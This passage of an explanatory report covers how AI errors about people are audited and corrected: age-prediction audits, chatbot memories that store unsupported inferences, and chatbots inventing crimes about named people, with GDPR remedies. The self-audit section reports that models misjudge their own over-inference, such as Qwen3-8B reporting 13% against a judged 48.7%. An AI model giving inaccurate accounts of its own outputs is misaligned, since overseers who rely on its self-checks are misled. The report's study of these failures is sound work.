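If OpenAI did use the checks as labels, the problem of selective labels would be harder to fix than in the welfare office, which could open the file of anyone it flagged. OpenAI depends on users to come forward, and those who do are mostly adults who want their access back. A minor who passes as an adult already has full access and good reason not to come forward.

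In the hypothetical case with a threshold of 30%, suppose that a quarter of the wrongly flagged adults verify their age.

| | People | Proofs of age |
|---|---|---|
| Adults wrongly flagged | 18 million | 4.5 million |
| Minors correctly flagged | 88 million | Almost none |
| Minors missed | 12 million | Almost none |
| Adults correctly left alone | 882 million | Few |

OpenAI would have millions of confirmed false positives and hardly any confirmed false negatives. If it retrained the model on the verified adults, the model would learn to score similar people lower. Suppose this halved the number of wrongly flagged adults, to 9 million, but also let through 4 million more minors with similar habits. Verifications would drop from 4.5 million to 2.25 million, and complaints would presumably fall too. Anyone watching only those numbers would conclude that the update had worked, although the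 share of minors missed would have risen from 12% to 16%.

The company could instead label as minors all the users who were flagged and didn't verify their age. But in this example that group includes 13.5 million adults who couldn't verify, refused to or didn't bother. About 13% of the labels would be wrong, and training the model on them would make it more confident in its existing mistakes.

Minors who state their true age are a better source. OpenAI could hide the stated age from the model and count how many of them it classifies as adults, without asking anyone for a document. OpenAI may have arrived at the 12% this way. But a 13-year-old who lies to get the adult version probably uses ChatGPT differently from one who doesn't. OpenAI could find some of the minors who lied by looking for statements of age in chats, but that would mean searching private conversations, and an adult may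 write "I'm 13" in a story or as a joke.

### What an audit would cost in privacy

A sound audit would therefore have to check the ages of a random sample of users whom the system treats as adults. In the example, these are 894 million people, 1.3% of whom are minors, so a sample of 10,000 would include about 134 minors. With a second sample of flagged accounts to establish how many minors the system catches, auditors could estimate that the system misses roughly 10% to 14% of minors.

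This precision depends on everyone taking part. If 90% of the adults agreed to a check but only half of the minors did, the audit would find 67 minors among about 8,950 people and put the miss rate at 7% instead of 12%. Auditors could reduce the bias by paying participants and promising that the result won't change their accounts, but then they would knowingly leave minors in the adult version, which many people would find hard to defend.

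The auditor should report errors separately for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, for new and old accounts, and by country. A model could correctly identify most 13-year-olds as under 18 and still have a high average error rate, because 17-year-olds behave so much like 18-year-olds. The auditor would need new people to test the model on after each update. OpenAI has promised not to predict the age of verified users, so an auditor who verifies people's ages first can't then run the model on them without an exception. The auditor could record the prediction before verifying a person's age, but comparing two versions of the model would require recording both predictions before verification.

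The main objection is that nearly all of the 10,000 would be adults who had given no reason for suspicion. They would have to show their face or a document to prove something the system had already got right, and any collection of identity documents can leak. Some people have no suitable document, and leaving them out would bias the sample. The auditor can limit the intrusion by keeping only the age group and the prediction, with no name or conversation attached, and by having an outside company handle and delete the documents, as Persona already does.

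One argument for the trade is that the system already draws on the habits and topics of a very large number of adults to protect minors. Without a random check, nobody outside the company can tell whether this intrusion achieves much. A sample also involves far fewer people than the alternatives that critics propose. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) asks OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving users access. Fowler's colleagues at the institute want the company to treat all users as minors until they prove they are adults. This would catch almost all minors except those who got past the check, but about 900 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the teen version. Checking 10,000 volunteers first would be a modest imposition and would show whether that is necessary.

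## What chatbots conclude about their users

ChatGPT's age model draws one conclusion about each account. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can draw many more, about a user's health, work or relationships. These conclusions can affect answers months later.

### How a guess gets into a profile

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) separates inferences from memories, which are facts the system has extracted from what the user typed. If Alice asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager about sick leave, the request can become a memory. Any conclusion about her rank at work, how she gets on with her manager or what illness she has is an inference.

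Storage can easily blur this distinction. Typically, a language model writes short notes about the user, and the software adds relevant notes to the model's input when the user asks a later question. Suppose a student writes that she has barely slept during her exams, and the model stores "User has insomnia". Months later she asks for holiday ideas, and the chatbot recommends quiet hotels because she sleeps badly. The model received the note without the original conversation, so nothing in its input showed that the insomnia was a guess.

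*MemGuard* (2026), which classifies errors in stored memories, separates notes that stretch a real remark too far (its example is "User has anxiety disorder") from notes with no source at all. Stored notes can also lose the speaker's uncertainty. A model told to extract lasting facts might record "I'm probably moving to Leeds" as "User is moving to Leeds". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) gives an alternative instruction that tells the model to keep words such as "probably" and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact.

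*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request, which the researchers identified by words such as "remember" in the user's message. They found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said, leaving about 330 that were not.

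Fifty-two percent of the memories contained psychological information, such as a note that someone feared failure when making major career decisions. A note like this can mislead even when the user's words give it some support, because it describes a lasting trait and the user may only have worried about one job offer.

### The MirageBench test

Over-inference is a claim about a user that goes beyond the available evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures it with MirageBench, a benchmark of 150 invented personas. Each persona has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet and living situation, but the chatbot sees only three facts in the persona's own words. One persona is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee. A third of the personas fit common stereotypes, a third defy them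 and a third do neither.

For every persona, each model wrote a dating profile, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, wrote a letter of recommendation, chose a $100 birthday present, described the user's home and named what stressed the user most. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model serving as an outside judge, then extracted every claim about the user and put it in one of four classes.

| Class | Example | Average share |
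|---|---|---|
| Grounded: repeats what the user said | Enjoys climbing (the user went climbing and loved it) | 25.9% |
| Reasonable: takes one common-sense step | Might be a night owl (the user was still watching anime at 4 a.m.) | 32.5% |
| Stereotype: relies on a group the user belongs to | Has a modern, functional apartment (the user is a software engineer) | 10.5% |
| Fabricated: has no basis | Wants to meet someone adventurous (the user mentioned climbing and a cat) | 31.1% |

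Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference. Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the over-inference rate averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

To check the judge, a person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing its answers. The annotator and the judge agreed on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about claims the judge had called reasonable. The annotator considered 14 of the 100 such claims in the sample to be over-inference. Adjusting the shares in the table to match the annotator's verdicts on each class would raise the average over-inference rate from 42% to about 46%, so the judge was probably a little lenient.

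That estimate depends on a single annotator. The judge is also a later version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate in the test, and a model might judge an earlier version of itself leniently. Sun and colleagues left a comparison with a second judge for future work.

### Tasks that invite invention

The rates depend heavily on the task.

| Task | Claims | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|
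| Describe the user's home | 31,238 | 57.8% |
| Letter of recommendation | 26,885 | 48.2% |
| Main source of stress | 20,085 | 39.8% |
| Weekend itinerary | 25,971 | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 20,052 | 28.5% |
| Birthday present | 19,385 | 27.0% |

Three facts about a person's job, hobby and cat are not enough to describe their home. The instructions also told the models to be specific, and asked for a "convincing" letter of recommendation. The judge counted a claim as unsupported even when the task required it. For example, if a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that the user was planning a trip counted as fabricated. Sun and colleagues accept that the rates for such tasks are upper bounds.

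The home and letter tasks together produced 52% of all over-inference. Without them, the overall rate would fall from 42% to about 34%, which is still high. Even the birthday present task, where a model could base its choice on the user's stated hobbies, led to unsupported claims more than a quarter of the time.

When the researchers asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, the judge faulted only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers. Much of the over-inference therefore seems to come from models writing the kind of text the task calls for. An invented detail does little harm in a gift suggestion that the user reads once, but it could do more if the system stored it as a fact.

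The 42% is not an estimate of how often chatbots are wrong about people, because over-inference is different from error. The judge chose the class from the three revealed facts alone, so an unsupported claim counts as over-inference even if it matches the hidden profile. For example, the Seattle engineer does read science fiction, but a model that guessed this from his job would be right without good evidence. A reasonable inference can also be false, since a person who stays up until 4 a.m. may do so only once a year.

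### Can a model audit itself?

A company may not be able to rely on its model to check claims before storing them. Sun and colleagues asked each model to sort the claims in its own responses into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference (13.0%), but the judge found more in its responses than in any other model's (48.7%). Kimi K2.5 reported the most (58.2%), while the judge found 43.1%.

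Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true correlation could be zero. The result also depends heavily on two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Without them, the correlation is only −0.33. A low self-reported rate is therefore no reason to trust a model, but there is too little evidence to treat it as a warning sign.

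Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label their own claims more strictly than others do. This would distort comparisons between models much more than comparisons within one model. To test comparisons within a model, they calculated an AUC, the measure of ranking used for the sepsis models. Here the AUC is the probability that a response with an above-median rate of over-inference gets a worse self-audit than one with a below-median rate. It ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6 Plus, and eight of the 12 models scored at least 0.75.

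A developer could therefore use self-audits to decide which of a model's responses to check first. But the test ranked whole responses, because the judge and the models had split them into different claims, so the test is weaker evidence that a model can pick out the one bad note in a profile.

### How guesses persist

In a small pilot, the same researchers had each model update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and the model removed only 0.4% of them per round. GPT-5.4 nano's profile ended with 15 because the model replaced about four-fifths of its entries each round.

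The pilot used only two personas. Its prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the growth is unsurprising. It is more worrying that Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had later contradicted it, since the prompt allowed such corrections. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described a first pleasure trip to a big city.

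Stored guesses can also change what users say next. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes from US census records. The users held 80 conversations with a support chatbot, which kept notes in every run but could consult them in only half. After every fifth conversation, a model tried to infer the user's attributes from all the notes so far.

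Access to the notes improved the chatbot's answers, but the notes also revealed more about the user by the later conversations. In 38% of its responses, the chatbot brought up something from an earlier conversation, often by taking it for granted. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the chatbot later assumes that the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds a detail, which goes into the notes.

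This is a feedback loop, and the researchers tested its strength by deleting the chatbot's mentions of randomly chosen attributes for ten conversations. Newly inferred attributes fell from 96 to 58 per 1,000. First-time disclosures fell 2.3 times as much as the researchers had predicted from the effect of each mention on the user's next message alone.

Users had no good way to respond to the chatbot's guesses. Correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and ignoring it often leaves it in the chatbot's notes. When simulated users were told not to state any attribute, some declined to discuss a subject. The chatbot's next guess then moved towards the more sensitive answer, such as having no health insurance, which made it more accurate for people without insurance and less accurate for people with it.

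A language model played the users, so the effects could be larger or smaller with real people. In a pilot with eight human participants, the model initially inferred more attributes about each participant with memory on than with it off.

### What makes people uneasy

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge inferences from their own chat histories. The researchers' tool, the Reflective Layer, extracted facts from each person's exported chats, drew inferences from those facts and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants rated six inferences that had stood out to them and six that the tool marked as most sensitive. One person had only 11, making 215 in total. These inferences show what a language model could conclude from the chats, which may differ from what ChatGPT had concluded.

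Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. They were generally more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. The 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.2. One woman did not dispute the conclusion that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't expected the system to work it out from her chats.

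The remedy people wanted depended on the problem. They wanted to correct or remove inferences that misrepresented them. One participant had pasted a job advertisement into a chat, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about that participant. The tool also inferred a habit from another participant's single request. Some people were willing to keep accurate but sensitive inferences, such as one related to gender identity or details of unpublished research, as long as they could restrict who used them. Participants also wanted information useful for only one task to expire afterwards.

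Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants were less comfortable with inferences about their relationships than about their interests. They were mostly young and familiar with AI, and anyone strongly opposed to such inferences would probably not have given a research tool their chat history.

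### Guesses about who is asking

A chatbot might also guess a user's gender or race without storing anything. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no clue to who was asking, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They then asked the models for the person's gender, race, income, location and education. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models that guessed usually described the person as White, well-off, urban and educated, and more often as a man than a woman.

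The high rates are hard to interpret because the prompt gave the model only two options for each attribute, such as male and female, with no "unknown", and instructed it to explain its choice. A model that chose one was following instructions, and might not guess when a user simply asks about cruises.

Panda and colleagues therefore looked for signs of guessing in ordinary answers. They compared three models' neutral answers with the answers the models gave after being told the user's gender. The neutral answers were slightly closer to those for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 mini had guessed male, for example, the average distance was 0.93 from its answers for men and 0.96 from its answers for women. The guess may have affected the answer, but the topic could also explain the difference. A question about investing may lead to both a guess of "male" and a businesslike answer,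 even if neither influences the other.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots' advice using 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled both through first names, explicit statements or past conversations, and race also through African American dialect.

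Whether an audit found bias, and in which direction, depended on the signal it used. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice examined, at least two signals produced clearly opposite results about which race received more favourable outcomes, and the same was true of gender. The result of an audit with only one signal would differ from that of the majority of signals 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so an auditor should report the result for each signal separately.

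The study also found that a model can treat people differently without identifying their group. OLMo 2 7B never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but its answers varied more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. Stopping a chatbot from guessing people's race would not correct the difference in treatment.

### Checking, limiting and expiring conclusions

The most direct correction is to check each note before storing it. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) describes a system that finds the message most relevant to each note and tests whether the message implies the note. If it doesn't, the system splits the note into single facts, tests each one, and revises or discards those that fail.

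In *ConsistencyGate* (2026), a model assesses a proposed fact several times, and the system stores the fact only if the average support is above a threshold. Repetition can catch random mistakes, but it may miss stereotypes. In the DAIQ experiments, the models' guesses about users hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test.

A check against a single message can also reject a true note whose evidence is spread over several conversations. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined notes that came with links to their evidence. A search of the wider history found support for about 60% of the notes whose links were insufficient. Roughly a fifth of all notes still had no adequate support.

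Some unsupported notes combine facts that are each true. If a user has mentioned a sister in Leeds and a sister who is a nurse, the note "User's sister in Leeds is a nurse" may be false because the sisters could be different people. In tests on 391 labelled notes, models did not consistently reject unsupported ones. Links to evidence still let a person check the conclusion. Sun and colleagues recommend also marking each stored claim as stated by the user, inferred from linked evidence or generated without evidence, but they did not test this.

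Letting stored facts expire limits how long an error can last. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) proposes different expiry rules for different categories of fact, so that a chatbot soon drops a meeting this afternoon but keeps the user's profession. Users could see the categories and move a fact that was in the wrong one. But expiry helps least with false conclusions about a user's identity, which may be the most important errors, because they would be in a category that lasts.

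A model can be told to abstain from inferences it lacks good evidence for. Panda and colleagues repeated their test with an instruction to avoid stereotypes and answer "Unknown" when there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, but some about education remained. Since every question was neutral, a model that always answered "Unknown" would have got a perfect score. A better test would include people who reveal something about themselves, to check whether the instruction suppresses sound inferences too.

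Companies can also prohibit sensitive inferences, but their systems may not comply. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation said that the company trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. But they found health data or other specially protected information in 7% of memories, or about 144. Users explicitly requested only 84 of all the memories, so even if all 84 contained sensitive information, about 60 others would have broken the rule. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

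A rule about storage also doesn't stop a chatbot from drawing a sensitive conclusion again from ordinary facts. Kaneko and colleagues had more success instructing the chatbot not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. In tests with two models, the notes then revealed about as much as they did without access to memory, and the answers kept most of the benefits of memory. Anonymising the users' messages or the stored notes lost more of those benefits.

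### What ChatGPT users can see and change

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several of these controls, though not every account has all of them. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, delete individual saved memories, or turn memory off. A list of sources may appear under a personalised answer, linking to the past chat, file or email that contributed to it. This is close to what participants in the Reflective Layer study wanted.

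However, OpenAI says that the summary may leave out details and that the sources may not show everything that shaped a response, so users may be unable to see and correct some conclusions. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but doesn't delete the information. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any other copies. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

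ChatGPT's Atlas browser has its own memories, which users control separately, so someone who clears ChatGPT's memory could easily overlook them. OpenAI gives an example that names two websites where a user regularly shops for tea, a habit the system can learn without the user mentioning it.

Preventing an inference is harder than correcting it. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people in the United States what a language model could infer from short texts, and their answers were only slightly better than chance. After learning what the model could infer, the participants rewrote the texts to prevent it and succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT's rewrites succeeded more often, and making the text vaguer worked better than paraphrasing it.

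Editing a memory corrects the stored record but doesn't change the model. A company could use the edits as training labels, but the labels would be unreliable. In the Reflective Layer study, participants were uncomfortable with 22 inaccurate inferences and 15 accurate ones. If they had deleted all 37, a developer who treated every deletion as an error would have been wrong about 41% of them. About a dozen other inaccurate inferences didn't make anyone uncomfortable, so users might never have corrected them.

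To get better labels, a company could show volunteers a random sample of the conclusions in their profiles and ask separately whether each was true and whether the system should keep it. The company could then use the false conclusions to help retrain the model, but it would need to limit the storage or use of true ones that volunteers didn't want kept.

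## False statements about named people

A chatbot can invent facts about anyone whose name a user types, including people who have never used it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but the answer was correct that he has three sons and that his home town is Trondheim. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), he said what scared him most was that someone could read the story and believe it.

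### Complaints to the regulators

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb took Holmen's case to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. In the complaint, noyb (2025) asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data and suggests a fine. Holmen had already written to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer".

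By then ChatGPT had started searching the web when users asked who someone was, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb objects that the false information may still be in the model, where Holmen can't check for it.

noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company because it considered the Dublin office a sales operation with no real power over the model. The case still moved from Norway to Ireland, whose Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending.

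An earlier complaint, from April 2024, was about ChatGPT giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". This complaint also moved to Ireland, in this case from Austria. The last step in the timeline on noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* is the complaint's transfer to an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025.

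Ireland's Data Protection Commission has closed at least one case about ChatGPT's training data. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone who had asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI answered that it didn't index its training data by person but could search for a specific identifier. It found no trace of the complainant's email address, and it promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The commission asked the complainant to say if this was unsatisfactory, heard nothing, and treated the matter as settled. The same offer would do little for Holmen, because nobody had written the false story about him, so a search of the training data for his email address wouldn't find it.

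### The reporter who became the criminal

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who reports on court cases. In August 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described him as a confessed child abuser, a con man who defrauded widows, and an escapee from a psychiatric institution. It also gave out his address and phone number. Bernklau had reported on the crimes it attributed to him. Magnussen and Böhme recount in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that Microsoft then installed a filter that stopped Copilot from using his name. The accusations stopped, but readers and possible employers who looked for Bernklau through Copilot could no longer find his work.

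Magnussen and Böhme sort false statements about people into eight kinds: errors of fact, role, relation, identity, time, location, context and inference. Bernklau's case is an error of role, as is that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT named Hood as a culprit in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. The cases of Holmen and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, are errors of fact. ChatGPT accused Turley of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that does not exist.

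Magnussen and Böhme consider wrong roles harder to handle than wrong facts, which they see as fairly straightforward because the main task is to remove bad information. Their view of wrong facts seems right for an out-of-date job title, but it is doubtful for Holmen, because there may have been no bad information to remove.

### Accuracy and the burden of proof

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that noyb relies on, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased in certain cases.

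The accuracy required of data depends on their purpose. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a candidate's wrong answers in an exam are not inaccurate data, since the exam exists to record what the candidate knew. A chatbot company might similarly argue that its product only generates plausible text and warns users to check it. European regulators' ChatGPT task force rejected at least the argument about warnings, concluding that they help users but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

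A company has to be able to show that it complies with the accuracy principle, but someone who invokes Article 16 has to prove that the data are wrong and supply the correct data. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, conclude from European, Dutch and German case law that this proof must be objectively verifiable. Holmen could meet that standard by showing that he has a clean criminal record and that his three sons are alive. The cases behind the standard concerned similar facts, such as a date of birth or the date a pupil left school.

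Many inferences are hard for the people they describe to disprove. If a lender's model predicts that an applicant will miss payments, she can't prove that she won't. If software concludes from an employee's face that he was angry, he can only say that he wasn't, and his word is not objective evidence. The software's conclusion may not be reliable either. In one test of eight commercial systems that read emotions from faces, accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%. People also can't challenge an inference they don't know about, and companies often withhold inferences as trade secrets.

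Legal scholars disagree about the remedy. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that data protection law treats inferences as opinions, which people cannot have rectified. They propose a new right to "reasonable inferences", which would require a company to justify its data and methods. Häuselmann and Custers reply that Article 16 covers all personal data, inferred or not, and that under the proposed right a company could too easily claim its methods were statistically reliable. Matsumi and Solove think a prediction about the future is neither true nor false, so it should be judged by whether it is fair.

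Matsumi and Solove have the stronger argument about risk scores, because only a test over many borrowers can show that a score is wrong, and no individual request will produce such a test. An individual can more usefully correct the inputs, such as an income figure, and ask for a new score.

### Whether the falsehood is personal data

These rights apply only to personal data, and it is disputed whether an invented story qualifies. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that it depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual. By that test, a detective story about a neighbour, written at a user's request, would probably not count as personal data. The answer about Holmen would count, because he asked a factual question and the answer used his full name and real town.

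Regulators disagree about whether a language model itself contains personal data, which affects what remedy a false statement requires. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers that personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores only fragments of words and the relations between them, so people have rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model. If Hamburg is right, an effective filter on the output could be enough. The privacy group noyb maintains that the GDPR applies to a company's internal data as well as data shown to users, which would make a filter inadequate.

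France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts that a model can contain personal data. But it thinks companies generally can't currently identify a particular person inside a model, and may be able to refuse a request on that ground. In *Models in the dark*, a survey of rectification and erasure in machine learning, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) say this is a dangerous loophole if regulators read it broadly.

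### Why deletion can't remove an invention

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Suppose its training data include 1,000 web pages that each introduce an otherwise unknown Norwegian by full name and home town, and 300 of these are crime reports. If someone asks the model about a name it has never seen, and it imitates those pages, it will produce a crime report about 30% of the time. None of the 300 crime reports mentions that person, so deleting any page that does would leave them all in place. It might also remove the few true facts that could have led to a better answer.

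To remove the falsehood by deletion, the developer would have to delete accurate reports about other people's crimes. Nobody has established that this is how ChatGPT came to accuse Holmen, but Grasshoff and colleagues make the general point that a model can generate information that was not in its training data. They conclude that a company has to examine the model itself to learn what it will produce about a person.

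Deletion is slightly more promising in Bernklau's case, because his byline probably did appear on articles about the crimes. Without those articles, the model might not have linked him to the crimes. But protecting his reputation this way would also remove his life's work as a journalist from the model.

### Filters and searches

An output filter for a name checks both the user's question and the chatbot's draft answer. A company can install one in minutes, and it works even if nobody understands the cause of the error. But it also stops the chatbot from discussing anyone else with the same name, and a misspelling may get past it. A narrower filter that blocks "Holmen" only when "murder" appears nearby would also block "Holmen has never murdered anyone". Grasshoff and colleagues cite documented ways around such filters and see them mainly as an emergency measure.

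Adding web search helped Holmen. When someone asks about him, the system searches for his name and adds the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. The model's parameters stay the same, so the falsehood could return whenever the search is off or finds nothing. The method also depends on the model interpreting the pages correctly. The top search results for Holmen may now be articles about ChatGPT calling him a murderer, and Bernklau's experience shows how easily a system can mistake a person's role in a story.

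Searching the web doesn't stop AI systems from inventing claims either. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, draw on web pages, but according to PPC Land, a Munich court found in 2026 that some of their claims about two publishers appeared in none of the sources.

### Changing the model

Fine-tuning, which noyb wants in Holmen's case, means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. A developer would write questions about him in many wordings, pair each with a good answer, and adjust the parameters until the model gives those answers. The developer first has to decide what a good answer is. A true account of Holmen's family would teach the model private facts about a man who never sought publicity. The alternative is to train the model to say that it doesn't know.

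It would be more efficient to do this for everyone. Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising errors about people more heavily in training, or fine-tuning models to decline questions about people who are not famous. This would protect people who never find out that a chatbot has made false statements about them. It would also make the chatbot less useful for looking up a local councillor or a little-known scientist, and the developer would have to decide how famous someone must be for the chatbot to answer questions about them.

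Editing is more targeted. Instead of training on examples, the developer calculates a change to a few specific parameters. In simplified form, one layer of the model turns a name into a list of numbers k and multiplies it by a table of parameters W. The result, Wk, influences what the model writes about that person. If v is the result that would produce the right answer, the developer replaces W with:

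W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v, as intended. But the table also processes every other name and phrase. For any other input q, the result changes by:

(v − Wk) × (kᵀq ÷ kᵀk)

The fraction on the right measures how much q overlaps with k. If a reworded question about Holmen has an overlap of 0.6, it gets only 60% of the correction, and the model may still repeat the murder story. If a question about another man with a similar name has an overlap of 0.3, it gets 30% of the correction intended for Holmen. Practical methods choose the change that disturbs common inputs as little as possible, which reduces this spillover but doesn't eliminate it.

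Tests of model editing have been discouraging. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that methods which changed one fact often failed to change the facts that follow from it. Putting the new fact in the model's input worked better. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) found that editing corrected about 38% of errors in realistic question answering, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. Those tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded, so an early mistake could not cause later ones. Both papers tested older models, but they give little reason to rely on an edit without checking it in many wordings.

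### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining from scratch. Exact methods guarantee a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. One such method splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a document's influence, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. The drawback is that each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data.

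Approximate methods adjust the finished model so that the unwanted text becomes less likely. They take much less computation, but traces may remain, and there is no standard way to verify that none do. Grasshoff and colleagues list further side effects. Performance can deteriorate sharply as the developer removes more data, and more for some groups of people than for others. Someone who queries the model before and after the removal can sometimes use the difference to reconstruct the deleted data, which may expose the person who asked for the deletion.

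Retraining the whole model without the data is the surest way to erase data from it, and by far the most expensive. Juliussen and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, argue that people are entitled to retraining under Article 17 because it is the only method proven to guarantee erasure. The CNIL considers retraining so expensive that a company may in principle refuse to do it.

This argument mostly doesn't apply to an invented falsehood, because unlearning and retraining both start from a list of data to remove, and in Holmen's case the list may be empty. A retrained model might stop calling him a murderer because training involves chance, but it might call him something else for the same reason. Unlearning can contribute to rectification if the developer then teaches the model the correct information, but this second step is fine-tuning and has the same problems.

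### Who has to make the correction

A person who complains about a chatbot's false statement may be writing to a company that can't correct the model. Suppose a developer publishes a model, a second company adapts it for customer service, and a bank puts the adapted version on its website. The bank's chatbot tells a customer that her accountant is a convicted fraudster. The accountant complains to the bank, which doesn't have the training data or the expertise to change the model. The developer has both but doesn't know that the bank's version exists.

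Grasshoff and colleagues call such derived models "models in the dark". The original developer's duties under the GDPR depend on how it distributes the model:

- If it keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it has to update only its own copy.
- If it gives the model to selected companies, it must make proportionate efforts to tell them about the correction. The CNIL would also have it send them the new version and, if necessary, forbid them by contract to use the old one.
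- If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it must take reasonable steps to inform others of an erasure request. No comparable duty exists for rectification.

Someone like the accountant, who wants a false statement corrected, is in the weakest position in the last case. It is also the hardest case in practice, because users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and Meta can't contact them all. Even a company that installs the corrected model can't be sure of the result, because it may have combined the original with other models and data during fine-tuning. The survey suggests that published models could include an update mechanism, as other software does, but notes that the files are very large and that nobody could force users to install the updates.

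The split also affects diagnosis. The most mature way to check what a model has memorised is to plant random information in its training data and see whether the model reproduces it. Only the developer can run this test, and it measures the model's general tendency to leak data, not what the model will produce about a particular person.

### A ruling in Georgia and a ruling in Munich

People can also sue for defamation. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes this as a limited remedy, because libel law mainly compensates for past harm and does little to prevent further false statements. Hood, the Australian whistleblower, dropped his defamation case in February 2024.

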